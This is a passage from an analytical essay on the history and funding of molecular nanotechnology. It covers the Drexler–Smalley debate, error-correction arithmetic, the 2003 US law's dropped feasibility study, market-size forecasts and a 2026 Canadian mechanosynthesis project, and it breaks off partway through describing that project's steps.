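Readers of the magazine did not treat Smalley as the clear winner. Merkle reported in Foresight Institute's *Letters about Drexler/Smalley debate* that the magazine later printed eight letters, five supporting molecular manufacturing, one clearly opposed and two sceptical. Merkle was hardly neutral, and people who write to magazines are not a representative sample of chemists. The view of Richard Jones, a British physicist, is more telling because he thought that Drexler's programme, also called molecular nanotechnology (MNT), would be very hard to carry out. Jones nevertheless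 argued in *Did Smalley deliver a killer blow to Drexlerian MNT?*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, that Smalley had not decisively refuted it.

The philosopher Otávio Bueno, in *The Drexler-Smalley Debate on Nanotechnology*, traced the disagreement to different goals, methods and theories. Drexler reasoned about machines as an engineer would, while Smalley wanted to know how a chemist would make each bond. The format also contributed, according to *Bounding an emerging technology*, a study of the episode, because the magazine's staff drew the two men into a broader effort to reduce complicated uncertainties to two polarised views.

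That polarisation suited an argument about whether assemblers were possible, but it was little help in predicting when they would arrive. Someone who believed Smalley would have predicted that they never would, while someone who believed Drexler would have learned only that they were possible. Neither man estimated in his letters how many years of work remained.

### Errors and how to correct them

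Smalley had also asked how an assembler would deal with mistakes. The National Research Council committee that reviewed the NNI in 2006 explained that in simple self-assembly, where molecules join by random motion, the chance of at least one error grows with the number of parts, until almost nothing comes out right. The same reasoning applies to any long process without error correction.

Suppose that making a product takes N steps, that each step fails with probability ε, and that the failures are independent. The product is perfect only if every step succeeds:

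**P(perfect product) = (1 − ε)^N ≈ e^(−εN)**

If one step in 1,000 fails on average, a product that takes 1,000 steps has a 37% chance of being perfect, and one that takes 10,000 steps has a chance of about 1 in 22,000. Taking ten times as many steps reduces the yield by a factor of about 8,000. The table adds two lower error rates and one of Phoenix's blocks, counting one step for each atom.

| Steps | One error in 1,000 | One error in a million | One error in a trillion |
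|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1.4 billion | Effectively zero | Effectively zero | 99.9% |

Drexler aimed for the error rate in the last column. In a passage that appears in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, he described short, thick arms, stiff enough to resist thermal vibration, that make one error in a trillion operations. At that rate, nearly all of Phoenix's blocks would be perfect, but large products would not. A kilogram of diamond, with about 5 × 10^25 atoms, would contain around 50 trillion errors, so a factory has to work despite faults.

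Error correction reduces the work needed because a mistake no longer ruins the whole product. Suppose that a factory divides the 10,000-step product into ten parts of 1,000 steps, tests each part, and throws away the bad ones. About 37% of parts pass, so the factory makes an average of 2.7 for each one it keeps, and a perfect product takes about 27,000 steps. If the factory tested only the finished product, it would need about 220 million steps, because only about one in 22,000 would be perfect. These figures assume that the test never misses a fault and that joining the parts introduces no errors.

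Checking every step can do even better. If a check caught and repaired 99% of mistakes as they happened, the error rate would fall from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. About 90% of products that take 10,000 steps to build would then have no errors.

A factory can also carry spare machines. Phoenix estimated that background radiation would disable 0.024% of his small devices each year. A group of eight with no spare would have about a 1 in 500 chance of losing at least one in a year. Adding a ninth device as a spare would increase the group's mass by one-eighth, and the group would then fail only if two devices broke, a chance of about 1 in 500,000. Phoenix calculated that using spares at the four smallest stages of assembly, where most of the machinery is, would make the whole factory reliable enough and add about 60% to the device mass.

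All of these methods require the machine to detect its errors. Phoenix proposed running a plate or probe over the faces of each block. This would detect a block that didn't fit its neighbours, but not every fault inside it. That may be enough for a block whose contents matter little, but a tool with an undetected fault could go on making faulty parts.

Living cells have molecular machinery that corrects errors, so the error problem does not show that assemblers are impossible. But a working factory needs either extremely low error rates or a reliable way to detect errors, and Drexler's error rates came from calculations. In 2014 Moriarty still listed error correction and seeing what the machine is building among the major obstacles (GiveWell, *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014*, 2014).

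### The National Research Council's verdict

The 2003 law that sent nanotechnology shares up also required a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" could manufacture materials and devices. The National Research Council committee answered yes to the literal question, because factories already used self-assembly to make membranes and simple medical sensors. It then chose to consider the harder question of whether a system could build complex products, with many components, to molecular precision.

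The experimental evidence came mostly from scanning probe microscopes, which include IBM's scanning tunnelling microscope. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Illinois covered a silicon surface with hydrogen and used a microscope tip to remove chosen hydrogen atoms. An Australian team later used the method to insert single phosphorus atoms into silicon at selected places. Another group carried out every step of a simple organic reaction with a microscope tip. These experiments showed that a machine could direct chemical reactions at a chosen site, but they were slow and difficult and did not build three-dimensional objects.

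The committee wrote that a practical factory would need a very low error rate, very high speed and nearly perfect energy efficiency. It acknowledged Drexler's technical arguments that a machine could achieve all three and identified no specific flaw in them. But it objected that many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated in experiments. Researchers could model the necessary tools on a computer but could not build them, and knowing that a structure would be stable is not enough to know how to make it.

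The committee concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency that such systems might eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and that the best research path could not be reliably predicted either. It recommended funding investigators who could produce experimental demonstrations that linked to the theoretical models and guided the long-term vision. The committee did not endorse Drexler's programme or recommend abandoning the goal.

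Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering had been more dismissive in 2004, saying they had seen no evidence for such machines in the peer-reviewed literature. But they gave the subject only two pages and relied on the exchange with Smalley, one paper and the opinion of a Harvard chemist, according to *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Open Philanthropy found no scientific consensus on feasibility and knew of no generally accepted proof or refutation. The experts it interviewed generally found some form of the technology plausible in principle. Its reviewer had previously worked with Drexler, interviewed only five people and did not assess the technical arguments himself, so the review is stronger evidence that the question was unresolved than that the technology was feasible.

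### What a forecaster could have learned in 2006

A forecaster who read the committee's chapter in 2006 would have had several reasons to think assemblers were not close, but no reason to call them impossible. No one had built the tools or measured an error rate for repeated mechanosynthesis. The committee judged that the theoretical arguments did not yet amount to a research plan. Engineers can estimate when they will finish a machine if they know which parts are missing and how fast each is improving, but in this case they did not know which parts would work.

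The committee compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on travelling into space by rocket, and to studies of space elevators, which would need cables made of a material that did not yet exist. The first satellite reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, but no one has built a space elevator.

The chapter's only calculation that resembles a timeline is for chipmaking, not molecular assemblers. If chipmakers kept halving the size of the smallest features they could pattern about every five years, they would reach the scale of atoms in about 40 years, or the mid-2040s. The committee warned that silicon transistors would stop working before then, which might remove the incentive to continue. Even if chipmakers kept to that schedule, they would have a way to pattern surfaces, not a machine that builds general products.

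Bayes' rule shows roughly how much the missing experiments should have counted. Suppose that in 2006 a forecaster had put the chance of an assembler within ten years at 20%. If one were that close, laboratories would probably have demonstrated several of the key steps already. If the chance of finding so few demonstrations was 10% with an assembler near and 90% otherwise, the likelihood ratio is one-ninth, and the forecast falls to under 3%. These numbers are illustrative, but the evidence from the missing experiments could be several times weaker and still outweigh the evidence from worldwide spending, because companies that wanted better coatings and batteries would have spent much the same whether or not an assembler was near.

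The forecaster could also have listed the results that would justify a shorter forecast. A tool would have to place a molecule, release it, reload and repeat the cycle many times, with a measured error rate, and then build a small three-dimensional object. Moriarty said in 2014 that nobody had done this with control over the path of every atom. He thought microscope methods might make tiny objects that way in about 30 years, if things went well, and that a more advanced technology was extremely unlikely before then. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2024) still described the technology in the existing literature as speculative.

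Drexler and Jones also disagreed about whether more money would have produced those results sooner. Drexler blamed slow progress on the belief that the goal was infeasible and on the lack of an organised engineering effort. He and Phoenix told Open Philanthropy that transformative forms of the technology might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. Jones thought progress had been slow mainly because the science was hard. Even so, he estimated that about $150 million over ten years, roughly what the NNI was then spending every five weeks, would significantly enlarge the field.

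## Did any of the money go to building assemblers?

Very little of the nanotechnology money went to building assemblers. The US Department of Energy eventually ran a programme on making things with atomic precision, but its funding peaked in 2018 at about $18.5 million, a thousandth of what Lux estimated the world spent on nanotechnology in 2012. In 2003 Congress came close to ordering a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible and how long it would take, but the final law left the study out.

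Supporters of assemblers blame the failure to build them on a lack of money, but sceptics say the money was lacking because scientists saw no way to build them.

### How the field moved away from its founding idea

In *Nanotechnology: From Feynman to Funding* (2004), Drexler argued that his idea of machines that build with atom-by-atom control had made "nanotechnology" a buzzword and set off the worldwide race for funding. By his account, the definition then grew to cover any technology with nanoscale features, so specialists in many fields could attach the glamour of Feynman's name to unrelated research. Leaders of the coalition that formed around the funding later tried to narrow the definition to exclude the machines themselves. Drexler thought that they misunderstood the idea's technical basis, distrusted its promise, and feared that public concern about its dangers would interfere with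 their funding.

One fact is awkward for Drexler's account: as Grodal found, futurists had at first welcomed the broad definition too.

The fear of public alarm is well documented. The software entrepreneur Bill Joy and the novelist Michael Crichton had warned of nanotechnology disasters, and Britain's Prince Charles had voiced worries. Smalley wrote that a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" should not scare people away from the field and that the NNI should go forward. Drexler quoted this passage back at him in *Drexler Smalley Debate*. Companies also worried about public alarm. Glenn Harlan Reynolds, a law professor who sided with Drexler, gave a charitable account of their reasoning. He said they hoped that people who had grown used to stain-resistant trousers and simple medical devices would react more calmly to talk of stranger machines. Rawstern (2003) collected his account with other statements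 from the dispute in *Molecular Nanotechnology*.

In 2004 the policy writer Adam Keiper made much the same case as Drexler in The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society. Richard Jones, the physicist who had defended Drexler against Smalley's supposed refutation, called this history "hugely misleading" in a comment on a later article of Keiper's. He said that Feynman's 1959 lecture was a loose set of ideas, not a single plan that the field could have abandoned. Some of those ideas had already succeeded, including writing at very small scales, which underlies modern computing, and layering materials with atomic control, which made white LEDs possible. If Jones is right, mainstream researchers could claim to be following Feynman as much as Drexler could. But this does not contradict Drexler's narrower complaint that the people organising the funding wanted nothing to do with self-replicating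 machines.

### The feasibility study that Congress dropped

The clearest evidence of that wish is in the drafts of the 2003 law. Representatives Sherwood Boehlert and Michael Honda introduced a House bill in February to give the federal nanotechnology programme a basis in law. In April the House Committee on Science heard from the president of the Foresight Institute, among others. When the committee met on 1 May to amend the bill, Representative David Wu proposed a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, and the committee adopted his proposal by voice vote, according to its report on the bill, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003).

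Wu's amendment required the National Academy of Sciences to examine the state of the technology, identify the main barriers, review relevant research and develop a consensus, "insofar as possible", on whether molecular manufacturing could work. If the reviewers found that it could, they had to estimate when it might be possible on a commercial scale and recommend a research agenda. Congress would have received that estimate within three years, while outsiders were left to guess the date from spending. NIH's *H.R. 766 Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* records that the House passed the bill by 405 votes to 19 on 7 May.

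The Senate committee's bill provided for two research centres rather than studies, according to the American Institute of Physics. Negotiators then agreed on a common text, which Senator Bill Frist submitted on 18 November (Congressional Record, 2003). The Senate passed it that day, the House passed it two days later, and President Bush signed it on 3 December. In place of Wu's study, the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (U.S. Congress, 2003) ordered "a one-time study to determine the technical feasibility of molecular self-assembly".

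Manufacturers already used self-assembly, so Tim Harper and Paul Holister of the consultancy Cientifica compared the study to asking whether a sharp knife could sharpen a stick. The Foresight Institute's *TNT Weekly deletion of MNT study from nano bill is a farce* quotes the remark from an industry newsletter. Harper and Holister assumed that politicians had confused self-assembly with assemblers. The journalist Howard Lovy disagreed in *Nano's got a brand-new bag* (2003), a post on his blog Nanobot. He thought people who understood the difference had chosen the words carefully.

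Lovy soon got better evidence from Nathan Tinker, an executive at the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade association. Tinker told him that the alliance's leaders had complained to McCain's staff about the "troublesome" study in the House bill. They argued that the government should concentrate on areas with fairly clear market potential in the next 15 years or so. Mark Modzelewski, who ran the alliance, nevertheless mocked the idea that a "devious cabal" had removed the study. But he also told a US News reporter that he doubted the new study would touch on molecular manufacturing, "knowing the parties influencing the study". According to the Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*, he said that neither legitimate scientists nor Congress were interested in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions".

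Tinker's account is good evidence that the alliance asked for the change, since he had no reason to invent it. It does not prove that the request caused the change, because negotiators often discard provisions that only one chamber wants. But the final law kept a version of another study from the House bill, on the responsible development of nanotechnology. The House had listed seven topics for that study, and the final text kept versions of six, omitting only the "distribution of molecular manufacturing development". Two separate deletions of the same phrase are hard to explain as an accident. The remaining topics included self-replicating machines and their release into the environment, so Congress ordered a study of how to handle such machines safely but declined to order one on whether anyone could build them.

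The deletion probably mattered less to the science than Drexler's supporters believed. The National Research Council committee took up the harder question anyway, though in only about four pages. A longer study might have produced a proper research agenda, but it was unlikely to reach a different conclusion about timing when the key experiments hadn't been done. The deletion may have done more harm as a signal to researchers and agency officials. Reynolds had written that a narrow reading of the clause might be an early sign that officials weren't serious about molecular manufacturing.

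### What did legislators think they were funding?

Keiper argued that Congress approved billions of dollars because its members believed in Drexler's version of nanotechnology. He cited a few phrases as evidence. Representative Michael Burgess told the House that the world was moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication". Honda spoke of "long-term, sometimes high-risk" research, and the White House website mentioned assembling materials atom by atom. Burgess seems to have had something like assemblers in mind, but Honda's words would fit almost any basic research.

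The House committee's report on the bill is a better guide because it explains why the committee wanted the programme. The committee listed computer chips and disk drives as likely beneficiaries, sunscreens that block ultraviolet light as a product already on sale, and new cancer treatments as a longer-term hope. It mentioned molecular assembly in a passage on ethics, where it urged researchers to study the concerns that such technologies might raise. The committee apparently saw assemblers as something to study and perhaps worry about, and justified the money with other products.

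The Act authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years, 87% of it for the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. Congress reserved some money for particular purposes, such as the $25 million a year it told the Department of Energy to spend on teams combining nanotechnology with systems biology, the study of how a cell's parts work together. It reserved nothing for molecular machines that build things, so a careful reader could have seen by the end of 2003 that Congress was not investing in assemblers.

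### The programmes that did exist

In 2004 Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two of the most active researchers on assemblers, wrote in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that no country had a national programme to design one and no university had a related project. Around 2009, Keiper reported in The New Atlantis that no US federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, not even to the exploratory experiments that the National Research Council had recommended in 2006.

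A little of the money may have gone toward building assemblers. Zyvex Labs, a Texas company devoted to atomically precise manufacturing, says it won some federal research contracts and matching state funds that supported this work. Jones also thought the NNI had probably paid for some of the research on using microscope tips to drive chemical reactions. But Keiper was right that no agency had yet offered money specifically for building assemblers.

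By Zyvex's account, the Department of Energy was the first to do so. David Forrest, who had known Drexler since his student days at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, became a technology manager in its Advanced Manufacturing Office in October 2012, according to the Foresight Institute's *DOE office focusing on atomically precise manufacturing*. The office began with small-business grants and later issued a call for research proposals that named atomically precise manufacturing as a topic. It defined the goal as making products in which "every atom is at its specified location relative to the other atoms". This sets a demanding standard for the product but doesn't specify how to make it. InterNano, a website about manufacturing at the nanoscale, lists membranes, catalysts, sensors and molecular circuits among the eligible subjects, alongside tools that put parts in position.

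Tina Kaarsberg, who took over some of this work, described the results in a 2021 talk, *AMO's Program in Atomically Precise Manufacturing and Nanocarbon Metals*. At the 2018 peak, the office combined $10.5 million of small-business money with $8 million from its research fund. The projects varied widely:

- Zyvex used a scanning tunnelling microscope to remove single hydrogen atoms from a surface and put other atoms in their place, with quantum computing and electronics in mind.
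- A University of Texas group tried to make microscope tips work 100 to 1,000 times faster, which addresses one of the main weaknesses of building with a tip.
- A team at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed a diamond-like tool that could extract single atoms, the closest of these projects to Drexler's mechanosynthesis.
- Temple University chemists assembled molecular building blocks into catalysts for making polyester, which has little to do with assemblers.

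Kaarsberg justified the work as a route to energy efficiency. By 2021 a large part of her office's plans concerned better electronics and cables made of copper and carbon. So the department spent even less than the $18.5 million on anything like an assembler.

In Britain, Philip Moriarty won a five-year grant of about £1.7 million in 2008 from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a government funding body, to test diamond mechanosynthesis with microscope tips. Open Philanthropy found that two non-profits promoting the goal, the Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, had a combined revenue of about $816,000 in 2013. The NNI spent about that much every five hours in 2015.

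| Programme or organisation | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Nanotechnology Initiative, 2015 | More than $1.5 billion | Nanoscale research of all kinds | Open Philanthropy |
| US Department of Energy, 2018 peak | $18.5 million | Atomically precise products and tools | Kaarsberg |
| Foresight Institute, 2013 | $814,135 in revenue | Promoting the technology | Open Philanthropy |
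| Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, 2013 | $2,194 in revenue | Promoting the technology | Open Philanthropy |

The largest effort may be in Canada. A Canadian company that prints banknotes bought the UCLA team's industrial partner, and Kaarsberg guessed that it had probably become the core of a $200 million national programme in atomically precise manufacturing, though she said little information was available. If the figure is right, the programme is larger than the $150 million over ten years that Jones thought would significantly enlarge the field.

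### Was money or feasibility the obstacle?

Drexler objected to how the money was spent as much as to the amount. In an open letter to the President, he said that short-term work on biotechnology, materials and microelectronics was worth doing, but not while the government neglected molecular machines. The Foresight Institute went further, accusing the NNI of using false arguments to reject molecular machines as a goal and of "crippling research".

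Supporters also described a circular funding requirement. In *Let the Nanotech Wars Begin!*, a report on a panel at the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, David Hughes wrote that defenders of the NNI said Drexler couldn't have money for experiments without a feasibility study, or a feasibility study without experiments. Hughes was firmly on Drexler's side, but researchers often face this problem, because agencies prefer proposals with preliminary results and someone has to pay for those results first. Jones, who blamed slow progress mainly on the science, acknowledged to Open Philanthropy that ambitious and uncertain projects had some trouble winning support from institutions.

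J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who later led the Foresight Institute, blamed the size of the funding. He argued in *Where Is My Flying Car?* that a large central budget draws in people who are good at winning grants and gives them a reason to attack outsiders whose ideas threaten their position. On this view, Drexler's programme might have done better without the NNI. The campaign against Wu's study fits the argument, since a trade association with an interest in the budget asked for the deletion. But one episode isn't enough to show that large budgets usually have this effect, and assembler research had received little money before the NNI existed.

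Sceptics reply that money was available to people with a credible experiment. IEEE Spectrum's *Is a Lack of Government Funding Holding Back Molecular Nanotechnology?* cited Moriarty, who had won his own grant, and suggested that others do the same and use their results to persuade governments. It noted that some leading advocates had instead kept publishing long theoretical works. It also cited Google and NASA's support for Singularity University, which taught people about the consequences of such technologies, but paying for courses is weak evidence of a willingness to pay for difficult chemistry.

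Jones made a stronger argument, that American politics could not explain why assemblers were absent worldwide. He estimated that the United States did only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology research, and said the quarrel between Drexler and his critics was irrelevant in China, Korea and Japan. If lobbying in Washington had been the main obstacle, a laboratory in one of those countries might have pulled ahead. But their programmes came after the American one and may have inherited its priorities and its broad definition of nanotechnology.

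Governments also funded research, under other names, that could lead towards Drexler's goal. Chemists and biologists learned to design proteins and fold strands of DNA into chosen shapes, using self-assembly methods that mainstream nanotechnology had developed. Drexler later came to prefer this route, which relies on self-assembly, the method named in the 2003 Act in place of "molecular manufacturing".

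The difficulty of the science seems to me the larger obstacle, because the money was also missing in countries with no quarrel over Drexler, and the few groups that got funding had demonstrated only isolated steps. But the two explanations reinforce each other. A researcher who thinks a subject will damage her reputation won't submit a proposal, and an official who sees no proposals will conclude that scientists see no promise in it. A list of serious proposals that agencies rejected would help to separate the two explanations, but Keiper's articles don't include one.

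### What the boom can test

The nanotechnology boom is a fair test of whether a field's total spending indicates that a technology is near. In 2018 the Department of Energy's programme was equal to about 1% of the NNI's typical annual budget. The other 99% had little to do with whether assemblers were near, so including it raised the total without adding evidence.

Spending on assemblers themselves would have been a better guide to their timing than total nanotechnology spending. If well-informed funders had believed that assemblers were ten years away, some government or large company would probably have spent far more than $18.5 million on them. The tiny budgets were therefore a reason to forecast a later arrival, which would have been correct. They were only modest evidence, because officials and companies also avoided assemblers for fear of alarming the public. Nanotechnology is thus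 a poor example of investors betting heavily on a capability and being wrong about its timing, since hardly any of them bet on assemblers.

The boom is even weaker evidence of whether spending makes a technology arrive sooner. Drexler and Moriarty expected very different waits for assemblers, and nobody spent enough on the problem to find out whether money could shorten them. Testing this would have meant funding several laboratories for ten years to attempt repeated mechanosynthesis and publish their error rates as they went. If Kaarsberg guessed correctly about Canada, a company may have begun a similar effort in private.

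## What had nanotechnology delivered a quarter of a century later?

By December 2026 nobody had built a molecular assembler. Several related promises had come true, mostly through work that would probably have gone ahead without the nanotechnology boom. Officials had also declared the best-known market forecast met two years early, but their count included the full price of finished goods. A company in Ottawa had come closest to Drexler's idea. It was pressing pairs of carbon atoms onto silicon and publishing its failure rate.

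### Scoring the promises

Clinton's best-known examples come from two speeches. At Caltech on 21 January 2000, he spoke of strong, light materials, the sugar-cube library and the detection of tiny tumours. Six days later, he praised publicly funded research in general in his State of the Union address, according to the transcript from govinfo (2000), the US government's document archive. He said that researchers would "soon" bring devices that "translate foreign languages as fast as you can talk", molecular computers as small as a teardrop and as powerful as the fastest supercomputers of the day, and the strong, light materials he had already promised. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s* mistakenly places the translation and computer promises in the Caltech speech.

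Mihail Roco, the National Science Foundation official who had proposed the NNI to the White House, gave a more technical timetable, which the National Research Council printed in 2006. He expected three-dimensional systems of nanoscale parts around 2010, and systems in which each molecule has its own structure and function around 2015.

| Promise | Source | Date attached | Position in December 2026 |
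|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular assembler | Drexler, 1986 | None firm | Nobody has built one |
| Material ten times stronger than steel and much lighter | Clinton, 2000 | "Soon" | True of single carbon nanotubes; doubtful for anything large |
| Library of Congress in a sugar cube | Clinton, 2000 | Perhaps 20 years or more | Roughly met for the printed text, around 2025 |
| Finding tumours of a few cells | Clinton, 2000 | Perhaps 20 years or more | Not met |
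| Translation at the speed of speech | Clinton, 2000 | "Soon" | Met, with a short delay, by software |
| Molecular supercomputer the size of a teardrop | Clinton, 2000 | "Soon" | Similar power in a small silicon chip; no molecular computer |
| Systems in which each molecule has its own job | Roco | About 2015 | Laboratory examples only |
| $1 trillion of products | Roco, 2000 | 2015 | Reported as met in 2013 |
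| $2.6 trillion of products | Lux, 2004 | 2014 | Probably missed by almost half |

Some of these verdicts depend on how literally one reads the promise. A common estimate in 2000 put the library's printed text at about 10 terabytes. Six of today's two-terabyte memory cards, which together take up about a cubic centimetre, would hold that text but not the library's films, recordings and pictures. The fastest supercomputer of early 2000 ran at about 2.4 trillion calculations a second. The graphics processor in an expensive phone now comes close to that speed, though at lower numerical precision, on a chip about a centimetre across.

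The comparison with steel is vaguer, because some steels are several times stronger than others. The best carbon fibres were already more than ten times as strong as ordinary structural steel when Clinton spoke. Single nanotubes are stronger still, but cables made from them are weaker than the individual tubes, because the tubes slide past each other as the load passes between them. The goal for detecting tumours is the one that has most clearly not been met. Most scans cannot find a tumour one millimetre across, which already contains hundreds of thousands of cells.

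### Counting to a trillion dollars

The forecast of $1 trillion by 2015 came from a National Science Foundation workshop in 2000. Roco's *International Strategy for Nanotechnology Research and Development* describes the figure as the value of products that nanotechnology would affect, estimated from information supplied by industry. In a later table, the National Nanotechnology Initiative extrapolated the forecast to $3 trillion and 6 million workers in 2020.

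Lux made a bolder forecast, reported in the trade magazine Assembly, that $2.6 trillion of goods, 15% of the world's manufacturing output, would contain new nanotechnology in 2014. Lux modelled 42 kinds of product and interviewed more than 100 people. It divided the trade into three stages, which Nordan described to the Senate as a value chain: raw nanomaterials such as nanotubes, intermediate products such as coatings and memory chips, and finished goods such as cars and phones. It then added up the sales at every stage, so a nanoparticle could count once when a chemical company sold it, again in the price of a coating, and a third time in the price of a car.

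Raw nanomaterials accounted for about $13 billion of the $2.6 trillion, or 0.5 per cent. Most of the rest was the price of ordinary goods. Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype* (2007) gave an example from Cientifica, a rival consultancy that calculated its totals the same way. A $100 dose of a drug containing 10 cents' worth of nanomaterial adds $100 to the nanotechnology market. Lux's figures included the full price of every Chevrolet Impala because one of its components contained nanoparticles.

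Removing the double counting shrinks the total considerably. The National Research Council cites Lux's own estimate that the same goods would represent $920 billion of value added, meaning sales minus the cost of purchased materials and parts. Even this figure includes all the work of assembling a car. The committee could not verify the basis of any of these figures.

A fairer measure might be how much extra customers paid because a product contained nanotechnology. UPI reported Lux's finding that such products sold for 11% more than comparable ones in 2005, when sales passed $30 billion. If nanotechnology accounted for the whole difference, it was worth about $3 billion to sellers that year, a third of what the world spent on nanotechnology research. But this measure misses products that nanotechnology made cheaper or made possible.

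The same method produced the announcement that the $1 trillion forecast had come true. *NSF Announces Availability of Market Report on Emerging Nanotechnology* (Bergeson, 2014) dates the announcement to 25 February 2014. The National Science Foundation and the NNI's coordination office had partly funded a new Lux study. According to the results printed in Lab Manager, sales of products containing nanotechnology rose from $339 billion in 2010 to $731 billion in 2012 and more than $1 trillion in 2013. The Foundation said the world had reached its target two years early.

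This was fair by the original definition, since the forecast had always concerned products that nanotechnology would affect. But the definition made the target easy to reach. Lux had expected half of all electronics to contain new nanotechnology by 2014, largely because chipmakers were adopting new manufacturing processes. Each time a chipmaker switched processes, whole phones and computers could count toward the total, although people might have bought almost as many without the change. The two sponsors also ran the programme that the result made look successful.

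Other counts produced very different figures. *Nanomanufacturing* (2014), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), cites estimates for 2010 of about $1.3 billion for nanomaterials and over $300 billion for the products that contained them. Nanowerk (2010) praised a study that counted only sales of nanotechnology itself and forecast $26 billion for 2015.

Lux's bigger forecast, of $2.6 trillion in sales in 2014, did badly even by Lux's own figures. It started well, since Lux had predicted $292 billion for 2009 and its later study put 2010 at $339 billion. But sales grew by about 43% a year from 2010 to 2013, and another year at that rate would have brought them to roughly $1.4 trillion in 2014, a little over half the forecast.

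In 2023 the NNI commissioned a new estimate of the US nanotechnology market from the Parnin Group, a Virginia consultancy. Parnin worked out the combined revenue of companies that clearly dealt in nanotechnology, leaving out many large firms for which it was only part of the business. *Small science, big impact on the U.S. economy!* (Kiley, 2023) reports a result of $67 billion to $83 billion for 2022, or $268 billion to $297 billion with the chip industry included. The Lux study's US figure for 2013 was higher, at $318 billion, because the two studies counted different things.

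Kiley, who worked for the NNI's coordination office, compared two decades of such revenue, close to $1 trillion, with about $40 billion of federal research spending and wrote of a "tremendous multiplier effect". The comparison leaves out the companies' own costs and what they would have sold without the programme.

### Where the successes came from

How much credit the boom deserves for a product depends largely on when researchers did the essential science and who paid them. Computer chips, which make up nearly three-quarters of Parnin's larger figure, are the largest success and needed the boom least. A smaller transistor takes up less room and usually needs less energy to switch, so chipmakers can fit more computing into each chip. They had been shrinking transistors since the 1960s and passed below 100 nanometres in the early 2000s, on a schedule the industry had drawn up before the NNI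 began.

The nanotechnology label brought chipmakers some help. By 2006 Albany NanoTech, a research centre at the State University of New York, had drawn $1.6 billion of investment from its partners, according to the National Research Council, and it housed part of the industry's research consortium. That probably sped up some work, but manufacturers had such strong reasons to shrink their transistors that they would have found the equipment somewhere.

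The programme's launch document, the White House's *National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000), predicted changes to almost everything, "from vaccines to computers to automobile tires". The change to vaccines took 20 years. The mRNA in a Covid-19 vaccine carries instructions for making a viral protein, but bare mRNA breaks down quickly and can't easily enter a cell. A lipid nanoparticle, a ball of fatty molecules about 100 nanometres across, protects it. The cell takes in the particle and encloses it in a small compartment, where acid gives one of the lipids a positive charge. This helps to break the compartment open and release the mRNA.

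Alec Bangham, a British scientist, described hollow fatty bubbles in the 1960s, and US regulators approved a cancer drug packaged in them in 1995. Between the 1990s and about 2010, Pieter Cullis's group in Vancouver and several companies developed the charge-switching lipids, mainly to deliver a different kind of RNA drug, which reached patients in 2018. Drug companies wanted that badly enough to pay for much of the work. The boom may have helped through general support for research on tiny particles, but the emergency money that raises the NNI's total arrived from 2020, after the particles had been shown to work.

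The boom did more for quantum dots. In a television, blue light shines on a film of dots of two sizes, which turn part of it into pure red and green. Alexei Ekimov saw the effect of size on colour in tinted glass around 1980, and Louis Brus saw it in liquids soon afterwards. Moungi Bawendi's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked out how to grow dots of uniform size in 1993. The three shared a Nobel Prize in 2023 for this work, all of which predates the boom. Televisions with quantum dots went on sale only in 2013. One supplier of dots for screens was Nanosys, which had abandoned its share offering in 2004. Venture capital from the boom years paid for its long search for a product.

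The boom's money probably mattered most for carbon nanotubes. A nanotube is a sheet of carbon one atom thick, rolled into a tube a few nanometres wide, and it conducts electricity well. Sumio Iijima's 1991 images started the modern field, but much of the research and most of the factory-building came after 2000. Producers built too many plants, and the National Research Council cited an estimate that they were running at no more than half capacity. Studies also found lung damage in rodents exposed to nanotubes, and by 2013 US officials had recommended limits on workers' exposure. A major use today is in batteries, where a small quantity of nanotubes carries current between the particles of an electrode.

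Nordan's favourite example of the boom at work also came from batteries. A123Systems used tiny particles of lithium iron phosphate, which give lithium ions a shorter distance to travel. It grew from a few dozen employees to more than 1,000 in four years, but went bankrupt in 2012. Many of the 2000s investors lost their money even though lithium iron phosphate later became one of the main chemistries for electric cars.

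Some of the boom's effects are too spread out to credit to any one product. Tim Harper, the Cientifica founder who had mocked the 2003 self-assembly study, also helped to start NanoSight, which sold instruments for measuring particles in liquid. In *Whatever Happened to Nanotechnology?*, he argues that such tools mattered more than the famous start-ups because companies need to measure a material before they can sell it. He counts 118 published international standards for the field. In 2025 the US National Academies recommended that Congress rename the NNI the "National Nanotechnology Infrastructure", according to the National Science and Technology Council. The proposed name implies that shared laboratories and equipment are the programme's most important legacy.

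### Building with single atoms in 2026

Kaarsberg had guessed correctly that there was a private Canadian effort. CBN Nano Technologies, in Ottawa, published two papers in mid-2026. The Canadian government's Strategic Innovation Fund and the Canadian Bank Note Company fund the company, though the papers do not give the total. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who had complained in 2004 that no country had a programme, are among the co-authors.

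Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual arrangement of a scanning tunnelling microscope in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. They replaced the needle with a small flat silicon chip and scattered tall molecules on the surface below, so that each molecule points up at the chip like a needle. Each molecule is a cage of mostly carbon atoms with three legs that grip the surface. A germanium atom at the top holds a pair of carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom.

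To place the carbon pair, the researchers go through the following steps at 4 degrees above absolute zero:

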